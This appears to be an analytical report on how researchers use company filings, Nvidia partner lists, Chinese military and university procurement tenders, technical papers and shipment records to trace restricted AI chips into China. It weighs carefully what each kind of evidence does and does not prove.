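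The first public evidence appeared in February 2026. According to *Agencia Comercial plans to invest over $120 million to cross into AI* (2026), an article from the Chinese business-news account 亚太商讯那些事儿, Agencia signed a letter of intent with RiCloud AI on 15 January. The letter set out preliminary terms for leasing B300-based servers, which Agencia was still evaluating. CBS describes an agreement signed this year, so the two companies may have made firmer commitments after January.

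In May, Agencia Comercial Spirits announced in its *Form 6-K* (2026) that a subsidiary in Singapore had agreed to provide AI cloud services for five years to a customer in "the digital financial services sector", for fees of up to about $374.4 million. Agencia did not name the customer, the chip model or the data centre. It warned that it might face delays in obtaining hardware and that the customer might not take all the capacity.

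Some simple arithmetic helps to connect the two contracts.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lease price per server | $120 million ÷ 300 | $400,000 |
| Number of chips, at eight per server | 300 × 8 | 2,400 |
| Lease price per chip | $120 million ÷ 2,400 | $50,000 |
| Customer's fees per month | $374.4 million ÷ 60 | $6.24 million |
| Monthly fee per server, if the contract covers all 300 | $6.24 million ÷ 300 | $20,800 |
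| Hourly fee per chip on the same assumption | $20,800 ÷ 8 ÷ 730 hours | $3.56 |

The $400,000 is what Agencia would pay to lease a server, which may differ substantially from what RiCloud AI pays to buy one.

The monthly fee per server works out to exactly $20,800, and $3.56 an hour is a plausible rental price for a chip of this generation. Both results suggest that Agencia planned to rent the 300 RiCloud servers to the financial-services customer. They don't prove it, because other server counts also give round monthly fees (240 servers at $26,000 each, for example), and the price may change during the contract.

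The 2,400 B300s would be a significant quantity under the November 2026 rule if the customer were Chinese. About 760 H200s reach the threshold, so the B300s would total more than three times the threshold even if each were no faster than an H200.

Agencia's later announcements point to Indonesia. In June, Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) announced that its Indonesian subsidiary had signed electricity contracts for a planned data centre, with two feeds of 55,400 kilovolt-amperes each. In July, Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) announced contracts for construction, network equipment and maintenance. Benzinga's *Agencia Commercial Spirits Expands Into AI Computing Infrastructure In Indonesia* (2026) reports that the site is in West Java, and that the construction contract is worth $40 million to $50 million and the network equipment $10.1 million.

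The electricity contracts give an idea of the scale. An eight-chip B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so 300 of them need about 4.2 megawatts, or perhaps 5.5 with cooling. One of the two feeds can supply roughly 50 megawatts, about nine times as much. Agencia was therefore either planning for far more hardware than the RiCloud lease covers or reserving power long before it needed it. A power contract limits how many chips a site can run, but it isn't evidence that anyone has installed them.

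By late November the services had not begun. EconoTimes' *Agencia Comercial Spirits Reviews U.S. Semiconductor Rule Before AI Services Launch* (2026) reports that Agencia was reviewing the new controls on remote access because they might affect when the services could start. Most shipments of these chips to Indonesia now need a licence. The 2,400 B300s belong under "planned" in a count of chips abroad until there is evidence of delivery.

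### What Yuxing told its own investors

An analyst can check one party's account of a lease against the other's. Yuxing published its annual report on 25 March 2026, ten weeks after the letter of intent. The report's management discussion covers set-top boxes, property, investments and the failed sale of the American data centre. It includes the sale of 50 bitcoins for $4.5 million, but nothing about B300 servers or a lease to Agencia.

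The group's finances make the omission more puzzling. At the end of 2025, Yuxing had HK$35.5 million in cash (about $4.6 million), enough to buy 11 servers at $400,000 each. Its 2025 revenue was HK$68.8 million, less than a thirteenth of the lease's value. It reported no other capital commitments at the end of the year, so it had probably not yet contracted to buy hundreds of servers itself.

Hong Kong's disclosure thresholds should apply to a purchase of this size. Yuxing had total assets of HK$1,887 million (about $242 million), so the 25% threshold for a shareholder vote was about $60 million. Buying 300 servers would reach it if each cost a little over $200,000. Yuxing has followed such rules before, when it published *Very Substantial Disposal Relating to Disposal of Land and Property* (2023) to announce that it had agreed to sell its American data centre for $110 million.

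There are several innocent explanations for the difference between the two companies' disclosures:

- The letter of intent may not have been binding, in which case Yuxing had no completed deal to report in March.
- Another company may own or finance the servers, with RiCloud AI as an intermediary.
- Yuxing may hold too small a share of RiCloud AI to include its business in the group's accounts.
- Yuxing may regard buying and leasing servers as ordinary trading, which is exempt from the announcement rules.

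The second and third would change the conclusion about who controls the chips. An analyst who took the $120 million figure from Agencia and the ownership from Yuxing without comparing the accounts would not notice that control was in question.

The two companies may also be closer than an ordinary supplier and customer, because both have a chairman named Li Qiang. Zonebourse's *Qiang Li*, a profile on a French financial-data site, identifies them as the same man, who has chaired Yuxing since 2017 and Agencia since 2025. But Li Qiang is a very common name, and sites that compile such profiles automatically sometimes merge people who share a name. The profile also credits him with founding one Shanghai electronics company and running another, and Yuxing's biography of its chairman mentions neither.

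A better test would be to compare the age, education and earlier posts in the two companies' own biographies. If these details match, the $400,000 per server may not be a market price, since the same person would have had influence on both sides. The lease might also count as a related-party transaction, which Agencia would have to describe in its annual report. Hong Kong also has rules for deals between a listed group and its directors, which cover companies in which a director holds at least 30%.

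### Does Nvidia count RiCloud as American?

Faisal writes that Nvidia's public filings classify sales to RiCloud AI as domestic, but doesn't explain how CBS established this. The filings alone are not enough to establish it, because the geographic table doesn't name customers and only buyers above the 10% threshold appear at all, even anonymously.

CBS may have asked Nvidia or reasoned from Nvidia's rule of counting revenue by the customer's headquarters. As with Aivres, the result depends on whether Nvidia uses the headquarters of the buyer or of its parent company, and Nvidia has not said which it uses.

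RiCloud AI may also be an indirect customer, in which case Nvidia would record the sale under the server maker's country. "Domestic" is therefore a reasonable guess about how Nvidia classifies the sale, and it should be labeled as a guess until Nvidia confirms it.

A seller generally needs no export licence to deliver servers from one American address to another, whoever owns the buyer, because the delivery is not an export. The controls apply when the servers leave the country, and the company that sends them abroad is responsible for any licence. A Chinese-owned company in California can therefore buy chips that its parent could not import.

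### Place, renter and use

The documents in this case are unusually detailed, but they leave the most important questions about use unanswered. The May filing on the cloud contract does not say where the servers will be, though West Java is the obvious destination. The renter is an unidentified company in digital financial services, which could mean a payments business, an online lender or a cryptocurrency exchange, in China or elsewhere. It could also rent the capacity to someone else. It might use the chips to detect fraud, train a language model or do something unrelated to finance, and neither Yuxing nor Agencia is required to tell investors which.

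The most valuable missing fact is where the renter is headquartered. Under the November rule, that helps determine whether the data centre needs a licence. It would also show whether the chain that begins with a Chinese-owned company in San Jose ends with a Chinese user. Agencia knows the renter's name, and a later filing might reveal it if the renter failed to pay or came to provide most of Agencia's revenue.

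### Cloud companies report spending, not chips

China's largest cloud companies buy far more than Agencia does but identify almost none of what they buy. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least RMB380 billion over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. The sum covers buildings, power equipment, networking and ordinary servers as well as accelerators, in China and abroad, and Alibaba did not say how many chips it would buy.

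Earnings calls, in which executives answer analysts' questions after publishing results, are sometimes more informative. In May 2025, a month after the H20 licence requirement, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had stockpiled enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November 2025, Tencent reported quarterly capital spending of about RMB13 billion, down roughly 25% from a year earlier. Its executives linked lower spending to the availability of AI chips.

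These statements are good evidence that the controls affected Tencent's purchases, because a chief executive or president has little reason to invent a shortage for investors. It is harder to estimate from them how many chips Tencent bought. Its capital spending of RMB13 billion, about $1.8 billion, would have bought about 60,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each. Tencent must have bought fewer, since that sum also paid for everything else in its data centres. But it could have used more chips than that sum would buy, because capital spending leaves out computing power rented from other companies.

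### Prospectuses of AI developers

A company going public must publish a prospectus, which describes its business, costs and risks in more detail than most annual reports. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of large AI models, published theirs in December 2025 before listing in Hong Kong. Both rent much of their computing power, so their spending on it appears among their research costs.

Zhipu's case is more relevant to export controls because BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. According to its prospectus, Zhipu spent about RMB2.2 billion on research and development in 2024, including roughly RMB1.55 billion (70%) on computing services. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computing spending would pay for about 12,000 accelerators running all year. At $1, a more realistic price for older or weaker chips, it would pay for twice as many.

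The estimate gives a sense of scale but is of little use for judging compliance. Zhipu could have spent the money on Nvidia chips that arrived in China before the controls, on Chinese chips such as Huawei's, or on a data centre abroad. An analyst needs the suppliers' names to tell which, but Hong Kong prospectuses often describe the largest suppliers only as "Supplier A" or "Supplier B", with a sentence on their business and location. A supplier may also keep its servers somewhere other than its listed location.

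MiniMax reported research and development spending of about $180 million for the first nine months of 2025, more than three times its revenue of about $53 million. Cloud computing for training was the largest part of that spending. The same uncertainty about chips applies, but the ratio shows how much these companies depend on rented computing power, and so how much a rule on remote access might affect them. Prospectuses are also useful because banks, lawyers and accountants check them before publication and investors can sue over false statements, but each company publishes only one.

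### Listed companies that lease out computing power

Companies from unrelated industries in mainland China have also announced large moves into AI computing. Lotus Health, a maker of monosodium glutamate, announced in September 2023 that a subsidiary would buy 330 servers with Nvidia H800 chips from the Chinese manufacturer H3C for RMB693 million. That is RMB2.1 million per server and, at eight chips per server, 2,640 chips in total.

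The announcement gives the buyer, seller, model, quantity and price, which is about as much as a purchase announcement ever discloses, but it cannot show that the servers arrived. Less than three weeks later, BIS published the rule that put the H800 under export controls. Whether the seller could deliver then depended on what was already in China.

Announced contracts can be a misleading guide to how many chips a company has. In March 2025, Hainan Huatie, a construction equipment rental company, announced a five-year agreement to provide computing services worth RMB3.69 billion to an unnamed customer in Hangzhou. About seven months later, it announced that the parties had ended the agreement and that the customer had never placed an order. A chip estimate based on the contract's value would have included a large cluster that did not exist.

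Cloud Factory, a Hong Kong-listed company with operations in Jiangsu, disclosed the exact price of a contract but described what it would supply only as hardware devices, software and services. Bulletin Express' *Cloud Factory (2512) Announces RMB519,709,680 Contract for AI Industry Base Phase II* (2026) names the buyer as Suzhou Huarui Network Information Service. The hardware might include Nvidia accelerators or Chinese ones, or be mostly storage and cabling, so the contract doesn't help estimate how many American chips are in China.

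### Who does not have to publish

Companies often describe chip purchases vaguely, for several reasons. Under accounting and listing rules, disclosure depends on price and financial effect, and a chip's model seldom changes either enough to require its own disclosure. Chinese rules also allow listed companies to withhold commercial secrets, including the names of customers and suppliers. Since the controls tightened, naming a restricted chip can attract attention from BIS, from American journalists and from Chinese officials who would prefer companies to buy domestic products. Companies therefore have the most reason to write "servers" or "computing equipment" when the purchase is one that export-control researchers most want to identify.

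Size thresholds strongly favour the largest buyers because they rise with the size of the company. Under Hong Kong's assets test, a company must announce a purchase that reaches 5% of its assets. For Yuxing, that was about $12 million, or 30 servers at $400,000 each. Tencent had assets of about RMB1.78 trillion at the end of 2024, which put its threshold at about RMB89 billion. Its capital spending for all of 2024 was about RMB77 billion, so even a single server order of that size would not have reached the threshold.

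Private companies leave the largest gap. ByteDance has a large H200 allowance, but it has no listed shares and publishes no annual accounts. Aivres is also private. Faisal calls the Chinese server maker Inspur the parent of Aivres and reports that Aivres formerly used the Inspur name. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* mentions only claims of partial ownership. The size of the stake matters because Inspur has been on the Entity List since March 2023 and Aivres is not on it, but Aivres has no shareholders' report where an outsider could look it up.

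The same article describes a chain in which almost no company had to publish anything. It began with Nvidia's sales to Aivres. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips operated by a company in Jakarta. That company had 32 server racks of a type that holds 72 chips, which gives 2,304 chips and matches the reported total. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

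*The Wall Street Journal* found this cluster through its own investigation. It was almost as large as the one Agencia planned, which outsiders could learn about from public filings mainly because a small whisky importer happened to be listed on Nasdaq.

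## What partner lists, customer statements and purchase tenders show about users

A customer story is a supplier's short article about how a named client uses its product. Chip designers, server makers and cloud operators publish them to win over similar clients, and the client usually agrees because the publicity is free. A good one can identify the user, the chip and the task together. But the supplier picks its happiest and most famous clients, its marketing staff write the text, and both sides approve it before publication. A client with something to hide won't agree to appear. A customer story is therefore decent evidence of a relationship between supplier and client, but the lack of one is no evidence against it.

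Partner lists have the same commercial purpose and give less detail. A chip designer lists other firms to make its technology look widely supported, and the firms join to display its badge. Neither side has much reason to update the listing when business stops. Sitonholy, a technology company in Tianjin, still calls itself an Nvidia "elite partner", according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, although Nvidia says the two have done no business for several years. The Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

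### Nvidia's partners in China

In mid-2026, Nvidia's website listed almost 1,000 partner firms, more than 120 of them in China. The Wire China, a business magazine, checked the Chinese partners against a database of government procurement records from WireScreen, an American company that sells data on Chinese firms. At least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations with military ties, most of which are on the Entity List. The count also includes partners that won bids to supply subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, or buyers whose names officials had removed from the records, which usually indicates a sensitive state body.

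The buyers included five of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that work closely with China's arms industry. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000).

The records did not show Nvidia products in every deal. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips by name or for chips that matched their specifications, but a partner may sell many other brands. Shandong Yiran, which had won contracts from a naval aviation university and an unnamed military unit, told The Wire China that none of these contracts involved Nvidia products. Even a sale that did involve Nvidia products might be legal. The controls have never covered Nvidia's weaker products, and a company in China may sell some of those to a university on the Entity List if they are made outside the United States and contain few controlled parts.

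Twenty-three of about 120 partners is roughly a fifth, but there is no comparison group to show whether that share is high. The Seven Sons are large technical universities that buy many computers, so any reseller that bids for Chinese university contracts is likely to supply one of them eventually. A researcher would need the same count for resellers of other brands to show that Nvidia's partners are unusually close to the military.

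Individual cases are more persuasive. Amax Information Technologies (Suzhou) won contracts worth more than 7 million yuan from four of the Seven Sons. Its parent is listed in Taiwan and says it is based in California. The largest contract, worth 3.25 million yuan, was for servers with chips matching Nvidia's specifications. It links a listed partner to a blacklisted buyer and a probable Nvidia product, although the records don't show whether Amax fulfilled it.

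Partner lists can also help researchers find companies that have reappeared under new names. Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List, was once a major Nvidia partner, but Nvidia no longer lists it. Nvidia does list Xiamen Yuanchou, known as Rithmax. Rithmax gave Chinese regulators phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use, and it markets four servers in the same words as Inspur. At least 22 inventors on its patent applications have the same names as inventors at an Inspur subsidiary. Some of these names could match by chance, but it is very unlikely that all of them do. The matches suggest shared staff or designs, but not necessarily shared ownership. Corporate records list local government funds in Xiamen as Rithmax's owners.

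Nvidia replied that companies are free to join its partner network and "that does not mean they receive products from us". That is a fair caution about the list as a whole, but it is less convincing for SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller. SinoInfo has posted a letter from an Nvidia executive authorising it to sell data-centre products in mainland China, subject to limits on destinations, users and uses. Just below the letter, SinoInfo names two state-owned missile makers among its own partners. The page does not show that SinoInfo sold them any Nvidia products, but it gives Nvidia a specific reason to ask whether it did.

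### A "core" partner in Southeast Asia

In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that VSTECS works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. VSTECS is a technology wholesaler headquartered in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia's Key Southeast Asia Partner Is Part-Owned by China, CBS Investigation Finds* (Faisal, 2026). It calls itself a "core strategic partner" of Nvidia and owns four distributors that Nvidia lists as partners in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. Neither company responded to CBS, which said that nobody has accused VSTECS of breaking export rules.

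Most of the evidence came from documents that VSTECS and its shareholder Eternal Asia had published for investors. Eternal Asia, a Chinese state-controlled logistics company, owns a minority stake in VSTECS. In its annual report, it reports having "significant influence" over VSTECS, an accounting term for a say in a company's decisions that falls short of control. It is accurate to call VSTECS "part-owned by China", but the state's share is only part of that minority stake.

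VSTECS's headquarters matters more for export controls than its shareholder does. Because the company is headquartered in Hong Kong, suppliers need a licence to sell it advanced chips anywhere. In May 2026, one of its subsidiaries in the Philippines advertised Nvidia's Blackwell chips on LinkedIn. The subsidiary may not have had any of the chips, because a distributor can advertise before it orders or have a server maker ship straight to the customer. VSTECS or its supplier may also have had a licence.

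VSTECS reported $483 million of "AI-related revenue" in 2024, but this figure can't be used to estimate how many Nvidia accelerators the company handled. The category could include networking equipment, software and Huawei chips. VSTECS partly owns a Malaysian company that distributes Huawei chips.

### Request, award, delivery and use

Public bodies and many military units in China publish notices when they buy equipment. These notices are the main public evidence of who in China's military and research institutions wants American chips. A purchase goes through several stages, and the documents from each stage prove different things.

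| Stage | Typical document | What it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Notice of intent or tender | The buyer wanted the chip and planned to pay for it | Whether anyone could supply it |
| Award | Result notice or contract | A supplier agreed to provide it at a stated price | Whether it arrived, and where it came from |
| Delivery | Acceptance record, seldom public | The buyer received it | How it entered the country |
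| Use | Technical paper or patent | Somebody ran a particular task on it | Who owns the chip, and often where it is |

Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, that the university's management school had bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known supplier. "Bought" here means that the university had chosen a supplier and a price. The evidence is a result notice of 21 October, and EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) points out that the notice doesn't confirm that the cards were delivered or where they came from. The cards probably arrived, because Chinese purchasing agencies must check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce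 it as the winner.

Writers also tend to conflate the stages when they cite each other's work. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, first states that the PLA had "sought to purchase" Nvidia chips. Two sentences later, it cites the same procurement documents as evidence that the PLA "continued to purchase" them.

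Rented computing has no delivery stage. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each. The servers were for fine-tuning AI models and for reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan. If each covered one server running around the clock, the price was about 10.8 yuan per chip-hour. Another supplier offered a different Chinese university the less powerful H800 at 10 yuan per chip-hour, so one server per contract is plausible.

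BIS opened case-by-case licensing of H200s for China only in the month of those contracts. Unless licensed chips arrived almost at once, the suppliers must have been renting out servers abroad, using H200s that had entered China without a licence, or promising chips they didn't yet have. The records give almost no information about where the servers were.

### Six years of military records

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the largest public study of military tenders. John Costello, a former US cyber official who works at WireScreen, analysed over 3,800 purchasing records of Chinese military and government bodies from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name a specific accelerator model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Costello also traced 374 companies involved in supplying the buyers, from national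 distributors to firms with a single employee.

These totals count records. Each record can cover one card or hundreds, and a single purchase can generate more than one record. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute on the Entity List, failed to complete some of its bids for American AI technology and had to relist them in another form. If each attempt counts separately, a shortage of chips could increase the number of records. The totals are therefore good evidence of sustained demand but a poor measure of supply.

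The study also begins more than three years before the controls, so some of the A100 records may date from when the chip was legal to sell to most Chinese buyers. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to roughly the year before that chip was controlled. Sales to buyers on the Entity List could still have required a licence. The H100 records are harder to explain as legal sales, because that chip came onto the market only as the first controls took effect.

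WireScreen's title describes the PLA as "acquiring" chips, while The New York Times used the word "sought". The newspaper noted that the records include suppliers' agreements to deliver but do not document final delivery. Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. "Irrefutably" is too strong, because the records don't show what happened after the contracts were awarded. Still, suppliers kept winning these contracts for years, and it is very unlikely that all of them failed to deliver.

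Purchase tenders are often more specific about use than anything companies publish. In January 2024, a military cyber unit in Beijing sought four servers with A100 chips and required them to support hashcat, a tool for cracking passwords. Security researchers use hashcat legitimately, but a military unit is more likely to want it for breaking into accounts.

The Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles supplies for the whole PLA, awarded a 20 million yuan contract for computing time to Paratera, a listed Chinese company. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, that would pay for a year's continuous use of about 230 accelerators. It was a framework contract, which normally sets terms for future orders, so actual spending may have been lower.

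In the largest contract that Costello documented, the National University of Defense Technology awarded the distributor Digital China 396 million yuan ($55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes. A node is one server and may hold eight accelerators or none, so the cluster could have had up to about 3,800 accelerators.

McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined similar documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They describe hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of Chinese language models. Such modelling can show how visible an aircraft or missile is to radar and heat sensors. McFaul and Bresnick say the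 documents do not let them assess how widely the PLA uses American chips. Many of the tenders also require domestic technology.

An earlier CSET study found seven Chinese companies that the PLA or defence firms had selected to supply American-designed AI chips, and none of them was on the Entity List. An exporter that only checked its customers' names against the list would have missed all seven.

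### Universities and research institutes

Researchers and journalists have also found restricted chips in civilian tenders. In 2024, C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for *The New York Times*. It identified 12 state-affiliated organisations buying Nvidia chips that the United States had restricted since October 2022. Some of the organisations were on the Entity List, and others were large universities or laboratories.

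C4ADS later examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes in at least six cities bought at least 56 restricted chips worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 per chip. The chips were often part of much larger orders.

Only one of the four examples that C4ADS published shows a supplier agreeing to provide a named AI accelerator. It is an award to a state telecommunications institute for four A100s. The second example is a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten gaming cards, and no supplier had yet won it. The third covers Nvidia network switches, Dell storage and a Huawei server for a hospital. The fourth is for a facial-recognition server for a "smart classroom" and names no chip. If the total of 56 includes chips from tenders like Shanghai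 Maritime's, "procured" overstates the evidence for those chips.

C4ADS (2026) argues that its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips named in the available documents. This is convincing, since a buyer can ask for "a GPU server" without naming the chip, and private companies don't have to publish tenders.

Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. The outright purchases he itemised come to 20 chips.

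| Buyer | Chips | Total price (yuan) | Price per chip (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200 | 874,700 | 437,350 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100 | 769,800 | 256,600 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 1 H100, in a server | 355,000 | 355,000, including the server |
| Beihang University | 4 A800 | 489,000 | 122,250 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100 | 344,000 | 86,000 |
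| A public institution in Shenzhen | 6 A100 | 484,800 | 80,800 |

Northwestern Polytechnical's price is about $61,500 per H200, roughly twice the $30,000 used in the estimates above. You would expect a high price for scarce chips that have passed through several resellers, but small orders also cost more per chip, and the price may include tax and a warranty.

These records don't prove that anyone broke the export rules recently. When Reuters found similar tenders in 2024, Nvidia replied that they specified products that were exported and widely available before the controls tightened (Taipei Times, 2024). Old stock is a plausible source for A100s, A800s and H800s, which Chinese companies could once buy freely. H200s can't have come from such stock because the United States controlled them from the start, so any in China must have arrived under a 2026 licence or by an unauthorised route.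 The licensing policy doesn't cover buyers on the Entity List, such as Northwestern Polytechnical, so even a lawfully imported H200 should not have gone there.

Model names can also be ambiguous. The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which is on the Entity List, announced a 148,500 yuan ($22,000) award in June 2026 for "one batch" of RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) explains that Nvidia makes a weaker version of the RTX 5090 for China, and that the notice doesn't specify which version the centre was buying. The notice also omits the quantity, though the price would cover only a handful of machines. A notice like this is better evidence of whether resellers respect the Entity List than of China's computing power.

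### Hardware named in technical papers

In technical papers, AI developers often name the chips they used, partly so that others can reproduce the work and partly to show how efficient they were. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using 2.79 million chip-hours. That works out to about 57 days of continuous running, a believable length for a training run, so the two figures are at least consistent.

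The paper establishes a user, a chip model, a quantity and a use, while tenders and company accounts rarely establish all four. But it doesn't show when DeepSeek obtained the chips or who owned them. Nvidia could sell H800s to most Chinese companies until October 2023, so the paper is not evidence of a violation. It also isn't a full inventory of DeepSeek's chips, because the figures leave out earlier research and experiments, and a company has little reason to mention chips that it should not have.

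Some developers describe their hardware without naming it. In a 2025 paper on training large models without premium chips, the Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, listed the speed and memory of five accelerators, labelled "Device A" to "Device E". Device C has the same figures as the restricted A100, and Device D the same as the restricted H100. But the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China, also share those figures and have a slower link between chips. A reader can therefore identify the chip generation but not which version the team had.

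Combining many such papers gives a better picture of a whole industry. The Wire China reports that Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI development, looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Much of that hardware was legal when the developers bought it, and the data end before Chinese chips were as widely available as they are now.

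### Does China's military rely on Nvidia?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China's military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, as McFaul and Bresnick report. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that China has millions more domestic chips than its military needs, and that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far beyond the quantities in the tenders. In another statement, Nvidia dismissed the idea that China's military relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

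On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told senators that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The tenders clearly show that the PLA wants Nvidia chips. Units asked for them by name for years, even though the rules made them slow and expensive to get and Chinese alternatives existed. "A few dozen" also looks too low, since just two requests, one for sixteen H100s and one for four A100 servers that would hold eight chips each, add up to 48 chips.

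It is harder to judge whether the military relies on the chips, because nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much computing power the military has in total. Published tenders exclude secret purchases, which may or may not be mostly Huawei chips. Nvidia points out that some public tenders also specify Huawei chips.

Training a leading model takes a cluster of 100,000 chips, but the military tasks in these documents are much smaller, so the comparison with systems of that size doesn't settle the question either. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Two H100s can just hold such a model, and sixteen could run several copies. A laboratory can also rely on a few dozen chips to crack passwords or simulate airflow over a wing.

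Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in tenders are less than 0.01% of the median. Commercial companies that publish no tenders probably hold most of the rest, so tenders are a poor guide to the size of the illegal trade, though they are the best public guide to military interest in it.

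Some of those commercial chips may benefit the PLA indirectly. McFaul and Bresnick found military requests for systems built on DeepSeek's models, including one to control a group of unmanned vehicles. If DeepSeek trains a model on Nvidia chips and a military unit then runs it on Huawei chips, the unit has benefited from American hardware without buying any. Its tender would name only the model and perhaps the Huawei chips.

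## How analysts join company records to trade data

A tender or an annual report can show that an organisation wanted chips or paid for them, but it rarely shows how the chips travelled. Analysts trace that using trade data, the declarations and shipping documents that companies file when goods cross a border. These records can link a seller to a buyer, with a date and a value, even when neither company has announced the sale.

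### What a shipment record contains

An importer or exporter must tell customs what the goods are, their value, weight and origin, and who is sending them to whom. The carrier issues its own document, a bill of lading for a ship or an air waybill for a plane, which repeats many of these details. Commercial services collect the records, sort them by company and sell access. For example, Panjiva's *Aver Information Inc*, the entry for an electronics company with no known part in the AI chip trade, lists 1,323 shipments to the United States. Each shipment has a date, a supplier, a customer, a description and 43 other fields.

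The description is free text, so it may name a chip or just say "computer parts". The tariff code is more standardised because most countries take the first six digits from an international list, the Harmonized System, and then add their own digits.

| Code | What it covers | AI goods likely to be there |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units for computers | Complete servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some accelerator cards |
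| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator cards and the boards that hold them |
| 8542.31 | Processors as bare integrated circuits | Chips before assembly |
| 8517.62 | Equipment for sending and receiving data | Network switches |

None of these codes separates an AI server from an ordinary one, or an H100 from a gaming card. Countries' monthly totals for 8471.50 are free to view and can show a surge in server imports, but identifying the chips requires records of individual shipments.

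Data services sell shipment records for countries including India, Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia. China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore generally publish only totals. An analyst therefore usually sees a shipment into China as an export in the records of a country such as Vietnam or Malaysia, and may not see a shipment from Singapore at all.

The United States releases records of goods that arrive by sea but not by air, and companies can ask it to withhold their names. The main American ports in ImportGenius' *Aver Information Inc* are therefore seaports such as Oakland and Los Angeles. AI servers are valuable enough to ship by air, so these records can miss them. American export declarations are also confidential, so researchers tracking servers shipped abroad from California have to use the destination country's import records.

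### Matching names

Shippers write company names in Latin letters, often abbreviated or misspelled, while Chinese business registers list them in characters. The name "Huo Feng" could stand for many pairs of characters, each belonging to a different company. Analysts therefore look for a second match, such as an address, a director or a website, before they trace the company's owners.

*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates using public sources, identifies six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam sent batches of eight and sixteen A100s to Elb International in Hong Kong. A trade association's records connected Etron Vietnam to the website of a Chinese electronics group, and a press article identified Elb as a subsidiary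 of Suzhou Etron Technologies, which is listed in Shanghai. Both links point to the same group, and the list of subsidiaries in Suzhou Etron's annual report would be a good way to confirm them.

The other buyer was Chengdu Huo Feng Technology, which the group could not find in any register. The group had only the company's address in Chengdu's high-tech zone, where Huawei and others had agreed to build an AI computing centre, and suggested that the centre could have benefited from the chips. This is a guess, since thousands of companies have addresses in the zone and Huawei makes competing chips. The seller is also unknown, because the exporter on the record is a Malaysian freight forwarder.

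### Turning shipments into chips

After matching the companies, an analyst selects the shipments that probably contain AI hardware, first by tariff code and then by description, supplier and value per item. A $300,000 server very likely contains accelerators, because an ordinary server costs a small fraction of that.

Shipment descriptions need careful reading. One of the Malaysian shipments was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", although the H100 is not part of GeForce, Nvidia's gaming range. All Eyes on Wagner suspects deliberate disguise, but a clerk's mistake seems at least as likely, since someone trying to hide the chip would probably have left out its name. Another shipment was described as an "A100 GPU baseboard", which the group took to be a single card. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight accelerators, so the group's count could be too low by a factor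 of up to eight.

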